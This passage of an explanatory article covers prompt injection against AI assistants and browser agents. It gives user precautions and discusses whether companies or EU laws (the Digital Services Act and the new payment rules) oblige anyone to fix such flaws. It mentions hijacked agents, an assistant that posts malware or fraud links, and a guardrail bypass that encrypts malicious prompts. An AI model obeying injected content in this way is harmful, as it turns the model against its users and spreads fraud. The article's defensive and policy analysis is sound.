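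WeLiveSecurity also recommends software updates, security software, strong passwords and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The second proof protects an account if its password is stolen, but malware that copies login cookies may get around it. People should therefore close any page that tells them to run a command to prove they are human.

Agent users can reduce the risk by making precise requests. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the content determine what the agent should do. "Summarize the replies to this post" is safer than "deal with my notifications." Users can also run a browser agent in a profile where they aren't logged in to their email or bank, so a hijacked agent can't use those accounts.

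None of these precautions help someone who reads a false answer and has no reason to doubt it.

### Does anyone have a duty to fix these flaws?

Companies acknowledge the problem but show little sign of accepting a duty to fix every flaw. Meta calls prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" in all language models and offers the Rule of Two as a framework for developers. xAI dismissed Rehberger's reports, and the leak Adversa AI reported in June still worked in August, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026).

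The most relevant law is probably the European Union's Digital Services Act, which sets rules for online platforms and stricter ones for the largest. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists Meta, X and LinkedIn among the companies under the stricter rules. The European Commission added Reddit and ChatGPT in August 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) explains that these companies must publish risk assessments and outside audits every year. The reports cover systemic risks such as the spread of illegal content.

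An assistant that repeatedly posts links to malware or fraud seems to fit that description. But a duty to assess and reduce a broad risk is not a duty to fix a particular flaw by a particular date, and no regulator appears to have applied the Act to prompt injection. The Commission's ongoing investigation of Grok under the Act concerns sexualized images of real people, including children, that Grok made at users' request (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*). The outcome could still matter for prompt injection if it clarifies how far a platform is responsible for what its assistant posts.

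New EU payment rules are more specific about fraud. According to BEUC's *More protection when making payments*, a platform that knows about scam content and leaves it up will have to compensate payment companies if the content leads to fraudulent payments. Negotiators agreed on the rules in November 2025, as the European Parliament's *Payment services deal* announced, and Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026) reports that a committee voted on the agreed text in May 2026.

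These rules came too late for the 2025 campaign, and it is unclear whether they will treat an assistant's reply as content that the platform merely hosts. If they do, a platform that ignored such links after a warning like the one Nati Tal sent to X could owe money. It would still owe nothing under this provision if a link led only to the theft of a social media account.
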